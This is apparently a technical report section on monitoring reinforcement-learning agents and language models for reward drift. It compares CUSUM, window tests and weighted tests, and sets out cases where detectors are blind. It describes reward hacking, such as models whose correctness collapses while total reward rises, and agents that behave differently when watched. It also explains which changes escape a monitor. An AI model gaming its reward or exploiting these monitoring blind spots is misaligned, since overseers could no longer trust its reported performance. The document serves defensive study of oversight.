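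An external CUSUM with a fixed baseline, a slack of 0.01 and a threshold of 50 monitored the forest's errors. If the error rate jumps by 0.33 and stays there, this CUSUM should raise an alarm after about 156 predictions. It detected none of 100 such changes, because the forest corrected itself first. Updates within the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess errors, while the first tree replacement removed only 0.71%. When Minato and colleagues blocked all replacements, the CUSUM still detected only 49 of the 100 changes.

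Larger changes were sometimes harder to detect, because the forest adapted to them faster. With a threshold of 25, the CUSUM detected none of the changes that made the error rate jump by less than 0.11, 92% of those that made it jump by about 0.33, and 4% of those that made it jump by 0.50. The average peak of the sum rose to about 33 for medium jumps and then fell to 19 for the largest. Standard theory, in which a larger shift is always easier to detect, assumes that the shift is permanent, so it does not apply here.

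Minato and colleagues also prove a limit for errors that stay high for W predictions and then return to normal. If the sum starts at zero and rises by μ per prediction on average, the monitor misses the change with probability at least 1 − ε whenever its threshold is at least

μW + √((W/2) ln(W/ε)).

For a net rise of 0.32 that lasts 50 predictions, any threshold above about 29 misses at least 95% of such changes. That figure is the sum of the average evidence, 0.32 × 50 = 16, and an allowance of about 13 for chance.

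A frozen baseline cannot solve this problem, since the errors themselves return to normal. The other remedies all have a price:

- **A lower threshold.** A threshold of 8 reliably caught jumps above 0.15, but it caused too many false alarms once the classifier made some errors in normal operation. A threshold of about 22 worked for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40. For jumps below 0.12, no threshold was both low enough to detect the change and high enough to keep false alarms acceptable.
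- **A window test.** On simulated financial data, Page–Hinkley detected none of 1,080 changes with the adaptive forest, while ADWIN detected 1,063. KSWIN detected all of them, but only because the forest made no errors before the change. On streams with ordinary errors, KSWIN raised 8 or 9 false alarms per 1,000 steps and detected 71% of changes, fewer than CUSUM's 93%.
- **A forest without the adaptive machinery.** Page–Hinkley then detected 913 of the 1,080 changes. After the most severe change in a separate test, however, this forest's accuracy was about 75%, compared with 98% for the adaptive one.

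An agent that relearns after a change could erase a dip in reward in the same way, though Minato and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. A missed alarm may do the operator little harm if the agent has learned to do its job under the new conditions, but if it has found a way to collect reward without doing the job, the recovery in reward would hide the problem.

Chang (2026), in *Trivium*, also reports recovery without help from the detector. The system maintained a model of cause and effect and used CUSUM to reopen its conclusions after a change. Chang disabled individual parts and found that continued updating, not the CUSUM trigger, had produced the recovery from the tested changes.

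### Missed changes that hide later ones

A missed change can also make the next one harder to detect. In *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) study a program that estimates the mean of a noisy stream and discards old data whenever it detects a change. The stream is a general sequence of measurements that the program's estimates do not affect. If the program misses a change, its reference average mixes data from before and after that change.

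A missed improvement can make a later deterioration harder to detect. Suppose an agent's mean reward rises by half a standard deviation after 100 rewards, the detector misses the rise, and the mean returns to its original level after another 100. The reference average then lies midway between the two levels, so the fall looks half as large as it is. After 100 more rewards, the expected z is about 2.0. It would have been 3.5 if the detector had discarded the first 100 rewards.

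Gafni and colleagues propose a detector that tests every possible split of the data since its last alarm, as a GLR scan does, and raises its threshold as the time since that alarm grows. They prove that the loss of evidence from missed changes grows at most logarithmically with this time. Missed changes can contaminate the reference only to a limited extent, because a large and lasting change would have triggered an alarm.

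In one simulated stream of 1,200 observations with five changes, the program missed the second and third but detected a later one near observation 900. Across 5,000 simulated runs, its average total squared error grew in proportion to the logarithm of the stream's length, as the theory predicts. On a record of processor use at Amazon Web Services, it had a lower total error than a sliding-window average or an average that gradually discounts old data.

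The paper concludes that trying to detect every change is unnecessary and undesirable, because small or brief shifts add little squared error and a detector sensitive enough to catch them would discard useful data too often. This argument is sound for estimating a mean, but it applies to reward monitoring only if a small change in the observed reward also means a small loss of true reward.

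## Changes that leave the observed reward looking the same

A large loss of true reward can leave the observed proxy reward unchanged. This happens when an agent replaces one behaviour with another that the reward function scores equally, or when the designers' needs change but the reward function isn't updated. Research on reward drift has no standard term for this, so this report uses "proxy-symmetric change" as a working term for any change in behaviour or true reward that leaves the mean, or the whole distribution, of the proxy reward unchanged.

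The term "symmetric CUSUM" is unrelated and refers to a type of detector. Ahad, Davenport and Xie (2022), in *Data-Adaptive Symmetric CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, developed a CUSUM with the same trade-off between delay and false alarms whether the data change from one distribution to another or the reverse. Ordinary CUSUM already treats rises and falls in the mean of a normal distribution equally, but not increases and decreases in variance. The symmetric version still cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of observed rewards the same.

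### When the whole distribution stays the same

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained on several rewards at once. In one example, a model earns one point for answering a maths problem correctly and another for answering in fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone gave the right answer in 205 tokens, while a model trained on the sum of the two rewards gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens. Both answers earn a total of one point.

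Their mathematical model shows how hard such a switch can be to detect. Suppose 10% of answers are correct and short, whatever the agent aims for. If it aims for brevity, the other 90% are short and wrong. If it aims for correctness, they are long, and a share ρ of them are correct.

| The agent aims for | Total of 0 | Total of 1 | Total of 2 | Mean total | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
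| Correctness, ρ = 1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 100% |
| Correctness, ρ = 0.9 | 9% | 81% | 10% | 1.01 | 91% |
| Brevity | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 10% |

If an agent with ρ = 1 switches from correctness to brevity, its share of correct answers falls from 100% to 10%, but the distribution of its totals stays exactly the same. No detector that uses only the totals can respond to the switch:

1. If the answers are independent, every possible sequence of totals is exactly as probable with the switch as without it.
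2. A detector decides when to raise an alarm from the totals, perhaps with some random choices of its own. Its probability of raising an alarm by any given step is therefore also the same with the switch as without it.
3. Without the switch, every alarm is false. The chance of an alarm in the 100 answers after the switch is therefore just the detector's chance of a false alarm in those 100 answers.

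When a change leaves the distribution of observed rewards the same, f₁ equals f₀, so every log-likelihood ratio is log 1 = 0 and the CUSUM sum stays at zero. A CUSUM designed for some other change will still raise alarms, but no more often than before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in Lai's theorem is also zero, so the minimum detection delay is infinite. A longer record or a more sophisticated model of the rewards would not help detect the change.

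The argument also requires the order of the rewards to follow the same pattern as before the change. Suppose an agent succeeds at random in half its episodes, then starts to alternate between success and failure. Each reward is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a test that compares neighbouring rewards would soon detect the alternation.

A harmful switch between equally scored behaviours does not count as reward hacking under the usual definitions. Li and colleagues, like Skalse and colleagues, require the proxy to score the worse behaviour strictly higher. An operator still has good reason to care if the share of correct outputs falls from 100% to 10%.

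Training doesn't favour an exactly symmetric switch, because both behaviours get the same reward. The switch would have to come from chance variation in training or from a change outside the agent. When ρ is below 1, however, aiming for brevity gets more reward on average. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of training then leads the agent to aim for brevity, whichever behaviour it favoured at first.

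A switch driven by training therefore tends to leave some trace in the reward, though possibly a faint one. With ρ = 0.9, the trace is that totals of 0 disappear, and the divergence is −0.9 log ρ = 0.095 per answer. By the earlier delay formula, a CUSUM given both distributions needs about 97 answers to detect the switch at one false alarm per 10,000 answers. With ρ = 0.99, it needs about 1,000. Chang's *Trivium* makes this dependence on the size of the change explicit by guaranteeing detection only for changes that shift the monitored statistic by at least some positive amount.

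### When only the mean stays the same

Suppose an agent's rewards are normally distributed, and a change raises the reward by one standard deviation in half the episodes and lowers it by one in the other half. The mean stays the same, but the variance doubles.

This change doesn't make the sum drift upward in a CUSUM designed to detect a shift in the mean. With a slack of 0.5, the sum still falls by 0.5 per reward on average, but the extra noise makes chance alarms more common. Siegmund's approximation, adapted to the new distribution, predicts an alarm about every 100 rewards for a one-sided CUSUM with h = 5, compared with every 938 before the change. A window test with a fixed reference gives |z| ≥ 3 in about 3.4% of comparisons instead of 0.27%.

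An operator might notice the extra alarms, but they would be misleading because a two-sided CUSUM would signal a fall about as often as a rise. Most of the extra alarms disappear if the operator recalculates the standard deviation from recent rewards.

A CUSUM designed for the variance works much better. If z is the reward's distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio for a doubling of the variance is

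z²/4 − (log 2)/2.

Rewards more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, raise the sum. The average score is −0.10 before the variance doubles and +0.15 afterward. The +0.15 is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new normal distribution from the old one. At one false alarm per 10,000 rewards, the delay formula gives a delay of about 60 rewards, roughly the same as for a mean shift of 0.55 standard deviations.

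The reverse change, from the doubled variance back to the original, has a divergence of only 0.10 and takes about 95 rewards to detect. The symmetric CUSUM of Ahad and colleagues removes this kind of imbalance.

Tests that compare whole distributions can in principle detect this change, but whether they do depends on their settings. KSWIN with its recommended samples of 30 would rarely detect it, because the largest gap between the two distributions is only about 0.10 and the test requires a gap of about 0.5.

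rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* detector, part of a Python tool for monitoring training runs, also looks beyond the mean. It takes a baseline variance from the first 20 steps after a warm-up period and issues a warning when the variance at a later step exceeds three times that value. At six times the baseline, the warning becomes critical. A doubling stays below both limits, except when noise in a small batch pushes the estimate up.

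The tool can also apply Hartigan's dip test, which checks for two peaks in up to 200 individual rewards. Two peaks could appear if some samples exploit the reward function and others do not. But two equally common normal distributions merge into a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and here they are exactly two apart, so there is no second peak to detect. To catch a doubling of the variance, an operator could lower the variance limit, which would cause more false alarms, or accumulate evidence over many steps with a CUSUM.

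### When a rise in reward is ambiguous

Even when a change moves the mean, the shift may not show how the agent's behavior changed. In the table above, the average total rises from 1.01 to 1.10 when an agent with ρ = 0.9 gives up on correctness and aims for brevity. It would rise by the same amount if the agent kept aiming for correctness but raised the share of its answers that are both correct and short from 10% to 18%. With that improvement, 92% of its answers would be correct, compared with 10% after the switch to brevity.

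A mean-based detector responds to both changes in much the same way. Counting totals of 0 could distinguish them, since those totals disappear only after the switch to brevity, but this works only because the example specifies the reward for each behaviour.

Another rlwatch detector, *Reward mean drift*, issues a warning when the mean reward has moved in one direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. According to its documentation, the cause may be reward hacking or ordinary learning, and the detector cannot distinguish them. The detector therefore never issues a critical alert, and the documentation recommends reading the model's outputs.

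This detector also misses most slow drift in a noisy stream, because a single step in the other direction restarts the count. If each step's mean has independent noise, the underlying reward must rise by about three noise standard deviations per step to have an even chance of 50 rises in a row. CUSUM tolerates reversals and would detect far slower rises, but its alarms are no easier to interpret.

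### Splitting the stream

The totals alone cannot reveal a fully symmetric change, so every remedy has to add information. Designers of drift detectors for classifiers have done the same. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* notes that detectors based on error rates often miss changes in the data that leave the error rate constant. It proposes monitoring the classifier's uncertainty about its predictions, and proves that this measure can reveal drift even while the error rate is stable.

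For an agent, the easiest extra information to record is often the type of task. Suppose the episodes that gained one standard deviation were all motorway drives, the ones that lost it were all city drives, and the two alternate. Each type then has an ordinary mean shift of one standard deviation. If each type has its own two-sided CUSUM, with thresholds that keep the combined rate at one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, the delay formula gives about 20 episodes of each type, or 40 in all. The variance test needed about 60 and would not have shown which type of drive had got worse.

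Separate streams also prevent a false alarm when only the mix of tasks changes. If city drives earn less reward than motorway drives and become more common, the overall mean falls even though the agent drives as well as before. But the streams must be split by the factor involved in the change. Separating day from night would leave both streams with the same mean as before, and evidence accumulates more slowly in each stream as more are added.

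When the reward is a sum, the operator can also monitor its components. In the example with ρ = 0.9, a separate CUSUM on correctness would detect the switch to brevity in about 5 answers instead of 97. With ρ = 1, the first wrong answer would reveal it. The training system has to calculate both components anyway, so the operator only needs to record them. Changes in the components can be just as visible in practice. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama language models on maths and programming tasks, correctness collapsed while the total kept rising in most of their runs with combined rewards.

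Li and colleagues also change the reward so that the two behaviours no longer score alike. Their method, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. A short, wrong answer earns 0, so a switch to brevity lowers the total reward and the agent has much less incentive to make it.

A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the method solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when training added the two rewards together. Its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. The method requires a reward component that deserves priority. To choose it, Li and colleagues briefly train on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model's behaviour least. This procedure selected correctness in all their tests. Neither separate monitoring nor gating helps if the correctness check is flawed.

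### Comparing the proxy with a trusted score

An operator who doubts the proxy can occasionally get a more reliable score, for instance from a human expert, and monitor the difference between the two scores. In the example with ρ = 0.9, suppose a person checks one answer in 100 and raises an alarm when two checked answers in a row are wrong. Before the switch, a false alarm occurs about once every 135 checks, or 13,500 answers. After the switch to brevity, the alarm takes an average of 2.3 checks, or roughly 200 answers.

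This is slower than a well-designed CUSUM on the totals, which would need 97 answers. But the checks' detection time stays the same when ρ = 0.99, where the CUSUM needs about 1,000 answers, and when ρ = 1, where the CUSUM cannot detect the switch. The checks take extra work, and they must be chosen at random so that the agent cannot behave differently when someone is watching.

Monitoring the difference between the proxy and trusted scores can detect a change in fewer checks than monitoring the trusted score alone, because hard tasks tend to lower both scores. If the two scores normally have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has only a fifth of that variance. By the delay formula, it then takes a fifth as many checks to detect a given fall in the trusted score when the proxy doesn't change.

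Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compare the proxy reward with the true reward. One of their six detectors calculates the correlation between the two in windows of 50 time steps and flags a drop of more than 0.5 from the value learned early in training. Another detects changes in their ratio. Both detectors need a true reward for every episode or step. The experiments had this because experts agreed in advance on a true objective for each simulated task.

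The correlation between proxy and true scores is also a poor measure for some proxy-symmetric changes. If the proxy gives every episode a score of 1, it has no variance, so the correlation is undefined. If an exploit raises every proxy score by the same amount and leaves the true scores alone, the correlation does not change. The difference between the proxy and true scores would reveal both problems.

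### Perturbing the evaluator's input

Another way to get more information is to alter an answer and score it again. If padding a short answer with harmless text lowers its score from 1 to 0, the score depended on length. If replacing a correct result with a wrong one leaves the score at 1, the score did not depend on correctness.

In the example with ρ = 1, 90% of the answers are either correct or short, but not both. These answers lose their point if their results are made wrong before the switch, or if they are padded after it. An operator who records how much each edit changes the score therefore has a new stream with a large shift at the switch, where the original stream has none.

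Such tests require permission to rerun the evaluator, edits whose effect on true quality is known, and a good guess about the exploit. Changing the layout of an answer, for example, would not expose a preference for brevity. Edits are harder to design for a robot, where a test might repeat an episode with slightly different friction to see whether a high score depends on a flaw in the simulator.

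Shihab and colleagues adopted perturbation in January 2026, when they revised their paper as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The revised paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the stress tests in reinforcement learning. The original version, from July 2025, reports the same figures for its six detectors, none of which uses perturbation. The match suggests that the figures come from the same results under a new description, so they are weak evidence that perturbation works.

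The original experiment used five training algorithms and 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and MuJoCo robots, and produced 15,247 episodes. Three experts labelled 2,156 of them and agreed closely. Shihab and colleagues calculated precision and recall from only these labelled episodes. They chose the detection thresholds by cross-validation on the same episodes, which may make the results somewhat optimistic.

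The precision would also be lower where hacking is rarer. For example, if 20% of the labelled episodes had contained hacking, the reported figures would imply false alarms in about 5.6% of clean episodes. At that false-alarm rate, about 13% of the alarms would be correct in a system where only 1% of episodes contained hacking.

### Comparing sequences of behaviour

An operator can also check whether the agent's behavior has changed, without using the reward. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) treats each episode as a string of visited states and measures how far it differs from a reference. One such measure, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The method requires a log of states and either a set of normal episodes or a known best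 route.

Lee and Shim's main test used a maze of 25 squares in which the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways the rest. They then altered these probabilities at random, at four levels of severity. Every episode lasted until the agent reached the goal, so its total reward was 1 both before and after the change, and a monitor of total reward per episode could not have detected it.

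Lee and Shim generated 1,000 episodes for each condition and tested ten measures of distance or similarity. They ran eight tests of each measure, covering the four levels of change with both a fixed choice of move in each square and a partly random one. Three measures, including a normalised Levenshtein distance, detected a statistically significant difference in all eight tests, and the weakest did so in five. None raised a false alarm in ten comparisons without a change, though this is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

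The significance tests overstate the evidence because they treated several overlapping segments from each episode as independent. The measures also indicate little about the severity of a change. With a fixed choice of move, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 without a change, 2.19 at the second level of change and 2.73 at the highest. Each comparison used 1,000 episodes, so the experiment does not show how soon an online detector would raise an alarm.

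In a second experiment, Lee and Shim used CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and raised gravity in seven small steps. The best measures detected a difference every time, while the plain Levenshtein distance detected a difference in three cases. However, Lee and Shim trained a new agent for each level of gravity. Agents trained separately can behave differently even under the same gravity, so the results may partly reflect the retraining. Neither experiment included an agent that exploited its reward.

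One of the six detectors from Shihab and colleagues is meant to catch misbehaviour. It learns how likely each action is given the previous two, and flags episodes whose actions are unusually surprising on average. It might miss the boat that circled the lagoon if the loop consisted of ordinary turns, because each action would then look normal in context. Comparing longer sequences of actions, or the places the boat visited, would be more likely to reveal the loop. But this would also flag a boat that had found a faster route to the finish, so someone would still have to watch the race to tell whether the boat was misbehaving.

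## Experiments in simulated control tasks and bandits

Simulations are well suited to measuring how quickly a detector reacts to a particular change and how often it raises false alarms, because an experimenter can introduce the change in one run and leave it out of another. They cannot show how common such changes are in practice, because the experimenter chooses their size, timing and suddenness. The robot and multi-agent experiments below alter the environment or the reward function, but the agent never learns to exploit its reward, so they cover only two of the four causes of reward drift.

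### Why some rewards in an episode deserve more weight

In *Drift Detection in Episodic Data*, an early version of their paper on deteriorating rewards, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) start by observing that a frozen agent's rewards are neither independent nor identically distributed within an episode. In HalfCheetah, the correlation between two rewards depends on their position in the episode as well as the time between them, so a standard time-series model with one fixed correlation pattern would not fit. In Pendulum, where the agent must keep a pole upright, reward variance is up to 100,000 times higher at some steps than at others.

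The total reward of an episode is a poor test statistic when some rewards are much noisier than others. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a change lowers the mean of each by 1. The mean total falls by 2, but the total's standard deviation is √101, or about 10, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations, compared with a full standard deviation for the first reward alone.

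The solution is a weighted total of the rewards in an episode. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of these rewards, which holds the variance of each reward and the covariance of each pair. The weight for each step is the sum of the corresponding row of Σ⁻¹. For independent rewards, each weight is one divided by the reward's variance, so the weights in the example are 1 and 0.01.

The table below shows the chance that a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change in this example when rewards are normally distributed.

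| Rewards used by the test | One episode | Ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 7% | 15% |
| First reward only | 26% | 94% |
| Each reward divided by its standard deviation | 19% | 79% |
| Inverse-covariance weights | 26% | 94% |

The first reward of a single episode gives a better chance of detection than the plain totals of ten whole episodes. Greenberg and Mannor found the same effect in HalfCheetah, where the noisiest rewards come late in the episode. In some scenarios, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with one or even ten full episodes of 1,000 steps each. The weighted tests did not have this problem.

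Correlation changes the weights further and can make some of them negative. If the two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.9, the weights are about 2.9 and −1.1. The second reward's noise is mostly shared with the first, so subtracting a multiple of the second reward cancels shared noise. When both rewards fall by 1, the weighted total falls by 1.36 standard deviations, the first reward alone by 1, and the plain total by 0.68.

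Greenberg and Mannor prove that the weighted test is at least as likely to detect the change as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, if the rewards are jointly normal and the change lowers the reward at every step by the same amount. They also prove that, without the normality assumption, the weighted test is at least as good as a test of the plain average if both use data from many episodes.

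The covariance matrix must be estimated from recorded episodes. A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so the full matrix would have about 500,000 variances and covariances to estimate. Greenberg and Mannor therefore averaged the rewards in blocks of 25 steps, which leaves 40 values per episode and 820 variances and covariances. With 100 reference episodes, the largest weights were on the right part of the episode, though some of the later weights were still noisy.

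### Setting the false-alarm rate by resampling episodes

Several times per episode, the monitor runs a sliding-window test that compares the last few episodes with a fixed set of reference recordings. In HalfCheetah, it ran the test 40 times per episode with each of two window lengths, 5 and 50 episodes, so a run of 50 episodes involved 4,000 comparisons.

Each comparison produces a p-value, the probability that normal rewards would give a result at least as low. The monitor raises an alarm when a p-value falls below a threshold. A Bonferroni correction for 4,000 comparisons would set that threshold at 0.00125% to keep the overall risk at 5%, which is far too strict for overlapping windows. Greenberg and Mannor's procedure, BFAR (Bootstrap for False Alarm Rate control), finds a threshold by simulation:

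1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference recordings, with replacement, and join them into an artificial stream.
2. Run all the planned tests on this stream and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this for many artificial streams.
4. Choose the threshold that 5% of the smallest p-values fall below.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one. BFAR also works for any test statistic, including CUSUM, and for several tests at once. However, the p-values come from a limited number of random samples. With B samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). If the threshold equals that value, no p-value can fall below it and the monitor can never raise an alarm. The published algorithm checks for this and stops with a warning.

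In 100 test runs on unchanged environments, the false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5%. Five alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%, so these runs confirm the method only roughly. In HalfCheetah, a rate of 5% per 50 episodes means about one false alarm per 1,000 episodes.

BFAR assumes that episodes are independent. A simulator guarantees this by starting each episode afresh. But if a week of rain lowers a driving agent's reward on many consecutive drives, drawing drives at random will separate them. The artificial streams will then contain too few long runs of low reward, and the resulting threshold will cause more false alarms than intended.

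### Results against CUSUM and a plain average

The experiments used three simulated environments, including Humanoid, in which the agent has to make a human figure walk without falling. Greenberg and Mannor trained one agent in each environment, froze it, and then tested every planted change in 100 runs. Each run began with normal episodes, so the monitor had to detect the change partway through.

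| Environment | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Window lengths, in episodes | Planted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 3 and 30 | Cost of action, noise in the actions, pole length, mass |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 and 50 | Cost of action, mass, gravity |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 3 and 30 | Cost of action, leg size |

Greenberg and Mannor compared the weighted test and two variants with three standard methods: a test of the plain average, a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5, and Hotelling's test, which looks for a change in the average reward at any step and in either direction. The "partial" variant uses only the 90% of time steps with the lowest values after weighting, in case some steps are unaffected. The "mixed" variant runs the plain average, Hotelling's test and the partial test side by side. They used BFAR to set the thresholds for all six tests.

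- **Pendulum.** The new tests detected every increase in the cost of action and all the added noise, usually within a few episodes. The test of the plain average failed to detect even a tripling of the cost.
- **HalfCheetah.** The new tests detected every increase in the cost of action. For an increase of 30%, the 5-episode window was enough for a fast alarm. An increase of 10% took the 50-episode window.
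- **Humanoid.** The new tests again detected every increase in the cost of action, while the standard methods had very low detection rates.

The weighted test's advantage over the plain average is convincing, because the theory predicts it and it appears in three environments. The comparison with CUSUM is less conclusive. Greenberg and Mannor divided each reward by the standard deviation for its time step before running CUSUM, which is better than no scaling but still gives noisy steps too much weight. They also used a single slack of 0.5, which is too large for small shifts. A CUSUM with a smaller slack that monitors each episode's weighted total would be a stronger competitor.

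Increasing the action penalty is also an unusually favourable change for these tests. Because the agents were frozen, they moved exactly as before, and only the reward calculation changed. This lowers the reward fairly evenly across the episode, the case for which the weighted test is optimal. A heavier robot or stronger gravity changes the movement itself, and the resulting drop in reward may fall mainly in one part of the episode.

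### When the weighted test loses its advantage

Weighting does not help if all time steps are equally noisy and equally correlated with the rest of the episode, because the weights are then equal. Greenberg describes the advantage as growing with the spread of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances of the separate patterns of noise in an episode. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. For example, two rewards that each have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, yet their weights are equal, so the weighted test is identical to the plain one. The published proof does not cover this case, but the theorem that the weighted test is at least as good as the plain one still holds.

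The advantage over an ordinary test of episode totals is also small when episodes are very short or nearly all rewards are zero, as in a game that rewards only a win. In these cases, each episode amounts to a single observation.

A change that raises some rewards and lowers others can make the weighted test worse than the plain one. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 10, if the first reward rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 5, the total falls by 4.9, but the weighted total rises by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. A test for falling rewards would then miss the drop. Greenberg and Mannor encountered this problem when they lengthened Pendulum's pole. Rewards at some steps fell, but those at the most heavily weighted steps rose slightly. The partial test failed there because the weights differed so much, though it worked when gravity was increased in HalfCheetah.

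The reverse happened when Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole. The average reward rose, but the weighted test detected drops in reward at the heavily weighted steps. They regard this as an early warning of a change that could later grow and cause damage. They may be right, but an operator who receives an alarm for "deterioration" should know that the agent's total reward may have risen.

Only the mixed test was reliable in every scenario. It never performed much worse than the best of its three components, even though running several tests at once requires a stricter threshold for each. In their conference slides for *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) summarise the principle behind the weights by saying that time steps with small variance are more informative. The pole-length results show why a monitor should not rely on those steps alone.

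### Two cooperating agents that are still learning

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested the harder case, in which the agents keep learning while the detector runs. They trained the speaker and listener, which have to agree on signals for the goal's colour, for 40,000 episodes and introduced a change at episode 20,000. In one scenario, they replaced the landmarks' colours, for example red, green and blue with cyan, magenta and yellow, so the agents' signals no longer matched the colours. In the other, they changed the reward function so that the new goal was the landmark farthest from the original goal. They ran each scenario three times, changing only the random seed.

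Their detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), processes the total reward of each episode in three stages:

1. It averages the totals of the last eight episodes.
2. It squares the change in this average since the previous episode. It then adds two-thirds of the result to one-third of the previous output of this stage, which gives a running measure of how sharply the average is moving.
3. It applies KSWIN to this measure, comparing the latest 10 values with a sample from the 15 before them.

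Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared PPR with two simpler versions. One applied KSWIN directly to the eight-episode average, and the other to the raw totals. The table gives averages over three runs, with delays measured in episodes.

| Detector | Delay, new reward function | Alarms before the change | Delay, new colours | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 10.7 | 262 | 8.3 |
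| KSWIN on averaged rewards | 104 | 298.3 | 52 | 300.3 |
| KSWIN on raw rewards | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 |

KSWIN's settings explain why the raw version raised no alarms. With samples of 10 and a significance level of 0.0002, KSWIN requires a gap of more than 0.92 between the distributions of the two samples. That gap can only be a multiple of 0.1, so it has to be 1, which means that every recent reward must be higher than every earlier one, or every one must be lower. If the rewards are independent and their distribution doesn't change, the chance of this is about 1 in 92,000 per test, or about 0.2 expected alarms in 20,000 episodes, which agrees with the results. Even a shift of three standard deviations would separate the samples completely only about half the time.

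Averaging creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Two consecutive averages share seven of their eight episodes, so they tend to move together, and ten recent values often all lie above or below the earlier ones by chance. Before the change, the detector raised about one alarm every 67 episodes. A detector that raised alarms at random at this rate would take about 67 episodes on average to raise one after a change. The measured delays of 104 and 52 episodes are no better than that on the whole, and the detector raised slightly fewer alarms after each change than before it, so these delays are not evidence that it responded to the change.

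### What PPR responded to

PPR's delays are harder to explain by chance. Before the change, PPR raised an alarm about once every 2,000 episodes, so a wait of about 250 episodes is short. If false alarms came at a constant rate, three delays with an average this low would have a probability below 1% in either scenario. The rate may not be constant, though, while agents are still learning. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also trained matching agents without a change and compared their learning curves. Counting PPR's alarms in those runs after episode 20,000 would be a direct check.

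Even if the planted change did cause the alarms, PPR probably did not detect the change in average reward itself. When an eight-episode average moves forward by one episode, it gains the newest total and loses the one from eight episodes earlier. If Rₑ is the total reward of episode e, the average therefore changes by

(Rₑ − Rₑ₋₈)/8.

A permanent fall in reward affects this difference for only eight episodes. After that, both totals cover only episodes after the change, and the difference returns to around zero. The later stages extend PPR's memory a little, but an alarm still depends almost entirely on about the last 35 episodes.

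In the runs with new colours, the average delay was 262 episodes with a standard deviation of 57. With only three runs, this means the earliest alarm came more than 180 episodes after the change. By then, PPR was comparing one set of post-change rewards with another. It may have reacted to bursts of unstable reward as the agents learned new signals, and so have been detecting unstable learning. Once the first few dozen episodes had passed, PPR could miss a change that lowered the reward without making it unstable. The two alarms from the raw version came thousands of episodes after the change, so they were almost certainly not responses to it.

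PPR's settings matter a great deal. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva varied them in the runs with new colours:

| Setting | Average delay, in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-episode average, weight of two-thirds on the newest value | 262 | 8.3 |
| Five-episode average | 674 | 21.3 |
| Ten-episode average | 1,100 | 8.3 |
| Weight of one-half on the newest value | 142 | 44.3 |
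| Full weight on the newest value | No detection | 0 |

A slightly shorter or longer average made the delay at least 2.5 times as long. The setting was chosen using the same three runs used to score it, so its score is probably optimistic. The runs with the new reward function are a fairer test because they used the same setting with different seeds, and their average delay was similar.

With only three runs per scenario, all of these measurements are imprecise. For the new reward function, PPR's delay had a standard deviation of 196 episodes, so a 95% confidence interval for the average delay extends from zero to about 740 episodes. Detecting the change in all three runs is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Three runs are enough to trust the difference between 300 alarms and 10, but not the differences in delay.

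### How bandits use an alarm

In the experiments so far, an alarm only notified an operator. In a bandit problem, an alarm can trigger an automatic response. The agent repeatedly chooses among K options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. For example, a website might choose which article to show each visitor and count a click as a reward. The agent's regret is the reward it loses, on average, compared with always choosing the best option at the time.

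Many agents use a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound). They add an uncertainty bonus to each option's average reward so far and choose the option with the highest total. In the standard version, the bonus for an option sampled n times in t choices overall is √((2 log t)/n). Rarely tried options get a large bonus, so the agent tries them again from time to time.

UCB works well when the options' rewards don't change, but it adapts slowly when they do because it averages over all past samples. If an option has averaged 0.8 over 10,000 samples and its true average drops to 0.3, it needs another 2,500 samples before its recorded average falls even to 0.7. A change detector can shorten this delay by triggering a reset that discards the agent's old samples.

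Even a very sensitive detector needs recent samples from every option. Suppose option A succeeds 80% of the time and option B 50%. By the 10,000th choice, UCB selects B only about once in 450 choices. If B's success rate then jumps to 95%, the agent keeps choosing A and succeeding 80% of the time, so its rewards contain almost no evidence that B is now better.

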